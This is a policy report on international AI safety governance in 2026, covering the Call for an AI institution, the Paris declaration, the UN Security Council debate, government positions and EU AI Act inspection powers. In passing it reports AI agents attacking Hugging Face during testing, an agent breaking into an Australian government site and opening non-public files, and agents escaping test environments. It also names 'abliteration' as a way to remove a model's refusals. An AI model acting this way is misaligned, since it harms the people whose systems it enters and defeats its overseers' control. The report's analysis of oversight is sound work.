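Stubb named three worries: biological weapons made with the help of AI, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems that kill. An institution that set standards for frontier models might help with the first two. It would do little about the third if governments treated their weapons as a national security matter and excluded them from the standards.

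Støre wanted the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to do more, according to Infocom. He saw the UN as wide in scope and the smaller groups as more focused. Talks among a few governments with working AI institutes could indeed move faster than talks among all 193 UN members. But most G7 governments had not signed the Call, and at Évian in June the G7 leaders had given frontier models one paragraph in their statement on growth.

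The organisers did not ask for a pause or a slowdown, although Støre said in the Finnish release that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control. The heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development that month. Finland and Norway asked for less than these executives did, which kept the Call acceptable to governments that want AI for economic growth.

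Other signatories' reasons varied. Wong, Singapore's prime minister, wrote on Facebook that the risks of AI cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. He wanted practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries. Albanese, the Australian prime minister, went further and asked for a pact between the United States and China similar to a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). He was in the United States partly to promote Australia's bid for a seat on the Security Council, and he argued that middle-sized countries should have more say over AI. Unlike the Call, the pact would place duties on the states that have frontier developers. In the reported remarks, he did not say who would verify that the two countries complied.

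Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific about verification than any of these leaders. ChannelNews reports that he told the Security Council on 23 September that evaluation and verification should keep up with AI development, so that states could see what frontier models can do and check that others were keeping their commitments. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. An inspection body would do the kind of checking he described, but his remarks did not commit Anthropic to admitting inspectors, and the company had reportedly turned down Britain's testers earlier that month.

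### Verification in the Paris declaration

Macron held his meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, with about fifty participants, many of them by video. It followed up on contacts between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The Élysée published the resulting text that evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the full text is also in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

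The signatories agreed on the urgency of "tangible and immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The first three items come up again in their commitments, but the word "verification" does not appear again.

The Paris declaration's closest commitment to verification is a promise to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent outside evaluation. Overseeing compliance is a form of verification. This commitment is firmer than anything in the Call, and companies signed the declaration.

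How firm this is depends on which authority is competent. For an American developer, that would most naturally be an American authority, and the United States did not sign the declaration. If its home country has set no standard, Alder has nothing to comply with. A middle power might argue that its own regulator is also competent if Alder sells its model there. The declaration does not rule that out, but the regulator would need powers under its own country's law to act.

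The promise on evaluation is weaker. Developers commit to support evaluations by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". In both cases, the developer apparently judges what is appropriate.

The Mythos 5.1 episode is a fair test of this wording. If the declaration had been in force in September, Anthropic could have replied that it was following its existing arrangements, citing the American organisations that reportedly had access. The declaration contained no promise that Britain could have invoked. The Call's line about trusted evaluation for countries in all regions would have given Britain a slightly better argument, but still no remedy.

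### Where the Paris text goes further than the Call

Companies signed the Paris declaration but not the Call, and this is the declaration's main advantage. In it, developers commit to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were under test, so a duty that applies before release addresses the problem more directly than a test at release.

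The shutdown promise covers only models that the developer still controls, so it excludes copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developers acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and said that any response should preserve the benefits of open models.

Governments promised whistleblowers, including employees, secure and confidential channels to report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This could be the declaration's most practical contribution to inspection, since employees are the people most likely to know about an undeclared model. However, a channel to the Canadian or Dutch government would be of limited use to someone working in California unless American law also protected them.

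All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and in a shared public collection. The collection might include test results and the methods of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The signatories also referred to an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation that could help make results comparable. A country without its own institute could then compare models from different companies. But whoever publishes a finding would presumably decide whether it was sensitive, and the results on cyberattacks and weapons, which worry foreign governments most, are the most likely to stay private.

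The Paris signatories recognised the value of sharing information about serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". ABC Color reported this as a plan to study the creation of a specific mechanism for international cooperation, but the signatories only saw value in exploring whether one would be useful, and they stated no tasks for it. The Call went further, with leaders asking UN members to explore an institution with named tasks.

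The Paris text has no capability thresholds, unlike the commitments that companies made at Seoul in 2024. The developers promised a means of shutting a model down but did not say when they would use it. The signatories mentioned the Seoul commitments as groundwork, so those may still apply to the companies that made them, but a company that signed only in Paris has promised less.

| Function | The Call | The Paris declaration |
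|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Governments coordinate common standards; an institution might set them | Common technical standards, and standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Evaluating models | Independent evaluators with "sufficient access" | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Verifying compliance | An institution that could "enable verification" | Oversight by national authorities |
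| Compelling access | No | No |
| Convening states | When a model crosses a threshold | No; early warnings and reports of incidents |

Under this report's definitions, governments that signed the Call endorsed the proposal for an institution, and those that signed only the Paris declaration hedged.

### Who signed in Paris

Reports conflict on which countries signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both list six: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

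Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* may explain the conflicting accounts of who signed. The Emirati newspaper separates the eight foreign governments whose leaders took part in the meeting from the five that signed alongside France. The eight are the same foreign governments that appear on the Dutch list. A Dutch official may have copied the attendance list, or the three extra governments may have agreed by the next morning, when the Dutch page appeared. The first explanation is slightly more likely because Stanciuc still reported six countries that evening, although the Netherlands signed the declaration and should know who else did.

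Britain and Japan are classified as "hedged" whether or not they signed the declaration, because it does not propose an institution.

| Government | The Call | The Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| The other fifteen launch countries and the European Commission | 21 September 2026 | Not on either list |
| France | Had not signed by 24 September | 9 November 2026 |
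| Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone | Not at launch | Only on the Dutch list |

Nine companies appear on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc counts ten, including Sakana AI. LawZero, researcher Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, was among the research groups that supported the text. The text stayed open to new signatories.

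Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. American companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, therefore made promises to foreign leaders that their own government had not made. Washington could overrule those promises, as it showed in June when its export restrictions in effect cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models.

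The European Union had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan. Germany, Spain and Singapore, which had endorsed the idea of an institution in September, were also missing from the list of leaders. They may not have been invited, so their absence is weak evidence of their views. But it means that most of the governments behind the Call had no part in the only text the companies signed.

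### Criticism, and the replies to it

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thought the Call was aimed at the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the effort to prevent harm but said governments were losing control over the companies, not the technology. According to cash.ch, he argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He thought the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

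Spielkamp is right about how long an international institution would take to set up, since the IAEA acquired its inspection rules slowly and the Call asks governments only to explore an institution. Existing law also has the penalties that the Call lacks. But his proposal depends on Brussels and Washington. Kenya and Singapore cannot enforce European law, or do anything if an American prosecutor declines to bring a case. Prosecution also usually comes after the damage, whereas a government whose hospitals are at risk would like to know beforehand what a model can do.

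Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that on the day of the launch, an interviewer on the public broadcaster NRK raised a similar objection with Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, asking him what an appeal changes. He more or less granted the point, but answered that governments had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means they had. He said there was no other solution when the research frontier lay with a few companies in a few countries.

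That is a reasonable defence of the Call as a first step for a country like Norway, which cannot regulate American developers at the source, but it does not show that an appeal will work. The two approaches are also compatible. Von der Leyen signed the Call as head of the institution that Spielkamp wants to enforce the law, and she could pursue both.

Critics of the Paris declaration, by contrast, found it too weak. The French AI safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc, who also noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Libnanews pointed out that the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

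The text supports the criticism, since it sets no penalty for a developer that refuses an evaluator and no date by which the common framework must exist. Macron answered, in effect, that each participant's commitment would guarantee safety. His office presented the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had also made commitments at Seoul, but in a separate text that governments only "noted". Having companies and governments sign the same document is a modest improvement, because a minister can now ask OpenAI about a promise that both of them made.

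The organisers of the Call would probably defend its vagueness on similar grounds. Stubb left the institution's form open to attract more governments, and the number of states grew from 20 to 32 in two months. Broad support helps in a UN vote but does much less for inspection, which depends mainly on the United States and China. Neither was among the first signatories.

Without waiting for the institution, Finland and Estonia, both launch signatories, sent a joint letter in November before the European Council's first meeting devoted to AI. The two governments asked for EU-wide measures to respond to serious AI incidents and said that Europe needed an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They also wanted Europe to invest in its own frontier models, partly to gain influence.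 Building evaluation capacity is a sensible hedge because an international body would also need skilled evaluators, though Britain already has such a capacity and still needed Anthropic's permission to use it.

Hungary, which was not among the Call's first signatories, asked for something closer to inspection. In October it proposed a team of independent, security-cleared evaluators and a network of national contacts for when a developer loses control of a model. On 1 December, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, its technology minister urged the EU to speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement. Hungary's earlier proposals included placing outside evaluators in laboratories that develop advanced models. Evaluators inside a laboratory would see far more than those who receive a finished model, including systems used only internally. But if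 the company could ask them to leave, they would have only the voluntary access that Britain's institute already had.

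## Governments that held back or refused

The first list of signatories to the Call, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026, has 22 names. It does not include the United States, China or seven middle powers: Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, Italy, Brazil and Poland. Twelve more states had joined by 20 November, and some of the seven may be among them. The governments' own statements are a better guide to their views than the list. Only the United States rejected an international body outright. Britain and Japan asked for cooperation on testing or standards, and the clearest evidence of the other five middle powers' views predates the Call.

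### Britain as an "honest broker"

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, addressed the General Assembly hours after Donald Trump had told it that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. According to The Journal (2026), Burnham wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier models that would ensure "the transparency and access we need to increase our preparedness". He argued that Britain was well placed to do this because it was America's closest ally and had deep ties with the EU. He also promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20, whose leaders will meet in Manchester in 2027.

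Of the five functions, Burnham clearly supported standard-setting. The "access" he mentioned could support evaluation, but in the reported speech he did not say who would receive it or what would happen to a company that refused. If Alder, the invented developer from the first section, accepted the British principles and then declined to lend its next model to a foreign institute, other governments could complain that it had broken a principle, but they would have no agreed place to take the complaint.

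Burnham did not explain in the speech why he was not among the Call's first signatories. The most likely reason is that Britain wanted to act as broker and would have found it harder to approach Washington after signing a text the Americans disliked. But Mark Carney signed, even though Canada depends on the United States at least as much as Britain does. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, also launched the Call while still hoping to bring in both Washington and Beijing.

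Britain also did not sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, partly because it thought the statement did too little to address "harder questions around national security", The Standard reported. That objection would make little sense against the Call, which is mostly about security.

The G20 does have advantages as a place to negotiate. Its members include the United States, China, the EU, five of the countries that signed the Call at its launch, and every middle power in this section except Poland. If Burnham obtained an agreement there, it would cover the home states of nearly every frontier developer, which the Call does not.

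The G20 has no permanent staff to test models or read developers' records, and its declarations are not binding. It usually hands technical work to other organisations. The best precedent is the 15 per cent minimum corporate tax that countries agreed through the OECD in 2021, with the G20's backing. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, calls the tax a major step that unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States on returning to office. A British agreement on AI could also unravel after one American election.

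Burnham repeated his plan on 9 November, when he joined President Macron's meeting in Paris by video. Three days later Kanishka Narayan, his AI minister, met Torgeir Micaelsen, the digital minister of Norway, one of the Call's two sponsors. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministers listed six areas for possible cooperation, including defence and computing infrastructure, none of which would create a joint institution. Under one, Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, a government body, would share testing methods and knowledge of what advanced models can do.

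The ministers also wanted "more complementary and interoperable" international governance. Interoperable rules can differ between countries as long as they work together, so Norway might, for example, accept the result of a British test instead of running its own. The ministers hoped to find ways for "UK and Norwegian initiatives" to reinforce cooperation in international forums, which suggests that Britain sees the Call as compatible with its G20 plans. Norway could benefit in practice because the British institute has tested models that Norwegian officials have probably never examined, though the institute can share only what developers have let it learn.

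The evidence now leans against Britain and Japan having signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, and neither country is among them. Ottawa last updated that statement on the evening of 9 November and described the list as open to new endorsements. The Canadian list agrees with the account in Al Bayan, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* and the Dutch list both count Japan among the first governments to endorse the text.

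The wording of the declaration also varies. In the Canadian copy, the signatories describe results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. Another published version adds verification to that list, the only place the word appears in that text. A government that signed the Canadian version would have signed a text that does not mention verification.

### Japan and different forms of oversight

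After the Paris meeting, Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi called for countries to exchange more information on how they assess risk, and cited the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute. According to the Lebanese outlet Libnanews, she also stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Libnanews paraphrased the remark, so the exact wording should not carry much weight, but it fits what Japan has done before.

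In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct, which leaves governments free to decide how to apply it. Takaichi similarly supports shared methods and separate national systems.

Takaichi's approach is quite different from Burnham's single set of standards. Under it, Alder might have to show its test records to a regulator in Brussels while cooperating voluntarily with the institute in Tokyo. The two bodies could still agree on how to run a cyberattack test and compare their scores, but they could not easily agree on whether Alder had complied, because its obligations would differ in each place. An international verifier would need at least one rule that applied everywhere.

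Takaichi's view leaves room for a small common rule on top of national differences, as in the IAEA, whose members regulate their power stations differently but accept the same accounting for nuclear material. Japan has been subject to such checks for decades as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. In her reported remarks, Takaichi neither asked for a comparable arrangement for AI nor ruled one out, so Japan counts as hedged, whether or not it signed in Paris. One Japanese developer, Sakana AI, signed, according to the Canadian list.

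### India, South Korea, Italy, Brazil and Poland

India, South Korea and Italy, along with Britain and Japan, signed the May 2024 ministerial statement backing external evaluations, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. This suggests that the first three had hedged before the Call existed.

India has since put more weight on access to AI and on voluntary measures, as in the declaration of the New Delhi summit it hosted in February 2026. In November 2025, at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency. The compact would set standards. It could include a way to check that members followed them, but Modi did not present it as an inspection scheme.

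South Korea has been more active on safety than India, so its absence from the Call's first list is harder to explain. It hosted the 2024 summit jointly with Britain, runs its own AI safety institute, and chaired a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025. Two possible reasons for caution, both guesses, are that some of its developers want to compete at the frontier and that it has a military alliance with the United States.

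Italy also joined the Bletchley testing statement of 2023. It held the G7 presidency in 2024, when the OECD and G7 governments prepared the Hiroshima questionnaire for developers. Italy has therefore supported both outside testing and a mild form of monitoring, so backing the Call would have been a fairly small change in its position.

Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not on the Seoul list. Its diplomats have long preferred to discuss AI in forums where every country has a seat. In the Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, Brazil's representative warned against treating AI too much as a security matter and said that the General Assembly was the better place for a long-term discussion. In July 2025, Brazil hosted the BRICS summit, where the group, which includes India and China, adopted a statement that put the UN at the centre of global AI governance. The statement's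 choice of forum is close to that of the Call, which is addressed to UN members. But it does not settle the question of verification, because a UN-centred system might consist entirely of discussion and training.

Poland did not sign the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul ministerial statement in its own name, though the EU joined both. The European Commission signed the Call, but its signature does not commit Poland. Of the EU's five most populous members, Germany and Spain were on the first list, but France, Italy and Poland were not. Their absence would matter if the EU tried to negotiate as a bloc for an institution, as Hungary has urged it to do for an AI safety agreement.

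Brazil and Poland are better left unclassified than called silent, because a missing signature on the launch list is weak evidence and neither country had earlier committed to outside evaluation the way India, Italy and South Korea had.

Having a national testing institute does not by itself explain why some governments held back. Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that also includes the American one. But so do Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, whose leaders signed the Call.

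### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Two days after Finland and Norway published the Call, France convened a Security Council meeting on the risks of AI, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. A European diplomat said beforehand that the meeting's main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI escaping control, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*. The diplomat gave the example of a war started by algorithms reacting to one another.

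The Council heard from three company leaders and one scientist. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed requests. He asked for verification, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He went further than Burnham, who did not ask for verification, but in the reported remarks he did not propose a body to carry out these tasks.

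The day before the meeting, an OpenAI executive told reporters that Sam Altman would ask for benchmarks to measure what AI can do and to assess companies' safeguards. At the meeting, Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He also said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Benchmarks are a form of standard. Assessing a company's safeguards against them would be evaluation, or even verification if someone outside the company did it, and this part of his request most needed detail.

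In The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, calls the dangers "real and imminent" and describes a threat that no member of the Council could contain alone. The article does not quote him asking for a particular institution. His panel reviews evidence but does not inspect developers, so his official role was more limited than his language might suggest.

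The fourth speaker was Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He told the Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. His evidence is awkward for middle powers because controls on what a model may do can protect other countries from it but can also leave them without a tool they need in an emergency.

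Among the member states' speakers, Barrot called for an international framework to regulate the technology. Ed Miliband, the British Foreign Secretary, said the companies were telling governments "in stark terms" that they could not be left to prevent a disaster, and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". Both men wanted common rules, but in the reported parts of their speeches, neither asked for the institution the Call had proposed.

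Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, three of the Council's fifteen members, had signed the Call. The press concentrated on the executives and the large powers, so one of the three may well have defended it without being reported. A writer who has prepared G20 summits as a senior official argued in IPS Journal that the Council should have considered the proposal. Of the seven middle powers missing from the Call, only Britain was on the Council, so the meeting does not show that the other six had nothing to say.

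According to the same commentary, many members said that the Council's work should not interfere with that of other UN agencies. This preference for existing bodies can be sincere, because the Council has only fifteen members. A government could hold it and still support the Call, which asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms. The commentary's objection that putting everyone in charge leaves no one in charge is fair, given how little the UN's panel and dialogue can do.

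The United States opposed a global body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted the Council and similar forums to share best practices so that countries could build their own capacity, not to establish "a global regulatory scheme". He said worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure.

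Kratsios had a point about understanding, since experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and an institution that enforced a poor test could do harm. But a foreign government cannot understand a frontier model without access to it, and a developer can refuse access even to a good testing institute, as Anthropic reportedly did with Britain's. The need for understanding is therefore at least as good a reason for more access as for having no regulator.

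The IPS Journal commentary answers Kratsios by suggesting that governments decide what an AI body has to do and then give it the expertise and budget to do it. Its model is the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which a technical body assesses each country and members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so no country can block a report about itself on its own. The same rule in an AI body would avoid the veto that weakens the IAEA's referrals to the Security Council. Assessors would still get no facts about Alder unless Alder or its home state let them in.

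### How the Council's discussion has changed since 2023

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States convened the second in December 2024 and South Korea the third in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Members also met informally on AI several times.

In 2023 China, one of the two home states, said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the other, the United States, warned against using it to censor or repress people. Neither concern led directly to inspection. By the time Antony Blinken, then American secretary of state, chaired the 2024 meeting, Washington was willing to bring AI to the Council.

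South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the 2025 debate. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* lists the briefers as Guterres, Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi, none of them a company leader. Speakers called AI a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. One of the questions set for the debate was about how the Council could strengthen UN and other initiatives already under way, not about creating a new body.

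At that 2025 meeting, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He held essentially the same position a year later. The main change in American policy had come between December 2024 and September 2025, when a new president took office. A middle power planning an institution has to allow for such reversals in either direction.

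Anthropic moved the other way. In 2023 its co-founder Jack Clark told the Council to begin with measurement, but by 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, was asking for verification. The leaders who signed the Call had asked for it two days earlier. The reported parts of Barrot's and Miliband's speeches do not include such a request.

### The United States and China

The United States refused. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He wanted to encourage the technology and "not rein it in", and said that the government would watch it closely through the Department of Justice. He cited America's lead over China as a reason and again called concerns about AI a "hoax". Kratsios put the policy more moderately the next day and offered allies a share in the benefits. Both men ruled out an international authority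 over American developers, which would include an inspector with a right of entry. They did not rule out all international contact, and Kratsios suggested sharing best practices.

China has hedged on international inspection. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the world needed better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and that countries should give equal importance to development and security. China already regulates algorithms and training data at home and requires labels on AI-generated content, so it has no objection in principle to regulating developers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and spread access to the technology. This is closer to setting standards and sharing benefits than to inspection. Fu's "emergency response" could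 include convening states after an incident, but in these statements neither he nor Li offered foreigners access to Chinese laboratories.

The two governments have been more willing to talk to each other. Senior officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. They had also discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. When Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, Xi called for stronger communication and said that both countries had a duty to keep the technology under human control. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the next day that they had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue.

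An incident channel of this kind covers only a small part of the convening function, and only for two states. On the day the Council met, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files. If this happened again, a US-China channel would not oblige anyone to tell Australia, which would have to rely on its own security staff, OpenAI or American goodwill to find out.

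Middle powers could still benefit indirectly. To notify each other of incidents, the United States and China would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who receives the notices, and a wider institution would need to settle both questions too. The IPS Journal commentary calls for any new body to have an emergency mechanism like the one the two countries were reportedly working on. The risk for middle powers is that Washington and Beijing find their private arrangement sufficient. If both stayed outside a wider institution, it could still set standards and evaluate models that developers offered it, but it could verify little about the American and Chinese systems that most worry its members.

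### Refusal, hedging and missing signatures

Only one of these governments is on record as refusing. France, Britain and Japan hedged in 2026, after the Call was public, so they had a chance to back the institution and asked for something else. India, South Korea and Italy hedged earlier, and their labels are based on older texts that would be out of date if they signed later. Brazil and Poland are unclassified. In the table, an entry under "Does not ask for" describes the cited statements and indicates opposition only where the position is "Refused".

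| Government | Supports | Does not ask for, or opposes | Position | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | One set of global principles and standards; testing; talks through the G20 | A new institution; a legal right of access | Hedged | The Journal, September 2026; Cabinet Office, 12 November 2026 |
| Japan | Exchanges on risk assessment; different national approaches to oversight | A single system of oversight | Hedged | Libnanews, 9 November 2026 |
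| France | An international framework; independent evaluation | A new institution | Hedged | Hürriyet Daily News, 23 September 2026; Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November 2026 |
| India | External evaluation; a global compact on AI | International verification | Hedged before the Call | UK government, May 2024; Modi at the G20, November 2025 |
| South Korea | External evaluation; work on thresholds | International verification | Hedged before the Call | UK government, May 2024 |
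| Italy | External evaluation; reporting by developers | International verification | Hedged before the Call | UK government, May 2024 |
| Brazil | AI governance centred on the UN | International verification | Unclassified | BRICS leaders' statement, July 2025 |
| Poland | Represented through the EU in the 2023 and 2024 texts | No national statement on an institution in those texts | Unclassified | Bletchley and Seoul texts, 2023 and 2024 |
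| United States | Sharing best practices; national capacity; an incident channel with China | Opposes a "global regulatory scheme" | Refused | The Indian Express, 23 September 2026 |
| China | Regulatory frameworks; emergency response; its own cooperation organisation | Outside access to its developers | Hedged | Hürriyet Daily News, 23 September 2026; Li Qiang, July 2025 |

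## Compelled access in domestic and EU law

Some of the governments that left compelled access out of their joint texts already accept it at home. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a foreign developer to hand over records and open its model to testers, and can fine it for refusing. These powers apply in all 27 member states, whether or not they signed the Call. They also cover Mistral AI, so France has accepted that officials outside its government's control may examine a French model.

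### From a request for documents to a ban on sale

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documents, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, models on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

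Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the first section, sells its model in Europe and declares that it scored low on cyberattack tests. The European Commission would probably start by asking for the test records. The Commission's *Article 91* page says it can request any information officials need to judge whether Alder has complied. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because officials cannot judge a developer without reliable information. The power's weakness is that Alder's own staff find and send the records.

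The European Commission can test a model if the documents were not enough to settle whether its provider complied, or if officials are investigating a systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must first consult a board of member states and can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, access may include the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and every level of access that Alder's employees have. The Commission can also order Alder to switch off any logging of the testers' activity, which would stop the company from learning the tests and preparing for them. Alder may argue that an expert is not independent, but the Commission decides. A state has more say over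 IAEA inspectors, because it can reject one by name.

This is much more than the "sufficient access" that the Call asks companies to give. Employee-level access would let testers examine Alder's model with the safety filters off and compare the version on sale with the one in the test records.

If the results are bad, officials can ask Alder to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". Alder can offer its own remedies, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission keep the model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage.

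Fines apply at each stage. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the limit at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If Alder's turnover were 20 billion euros, the limit would be 600 million. If its turnover were 200 million, the limit would be 15 million, because 3 per cent would be only 6 million. Intentionally or negligently withholding access to the model is an offence in itself. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give Alder its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The Commission has five years from the offence to act, and each new investigative step restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years.

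### What the Commission has done with these powers

The EU could not compel access when it first wanted to examine a leading American model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos without getting access. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, though it had no legal power to demand access. By the time Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of testing Mythos 5.1, the Commission could demand access to any model on the EU market.

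The Commission has moved cautiously since then. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. In October officials were still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies.

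On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and which incidents happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said officials had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

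This is a discouraging start for the strongest law of its kind. A right to a company's records is of little use if the company did not notice the event, because officials would then have to study the model or the server logs themselves. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations were possible, which suggests that the Commission had not yet used its power to test a model. The caution is understandable three months after the powers began, but nobody will know how well the power works until the Commission demands access from a reluctant developer.

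### Company premises

Since August 2026 the AI Office has also had a right of entry, which the EU added when it revised the Act. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* allows officials to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary, and officials must get a judge's permission where national law requires it. The member states' draft gave inspectors powers comparable to those in competition cases, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. National governments therefore helped put into EU law a kind of power that no joint text on frontier AI includes.

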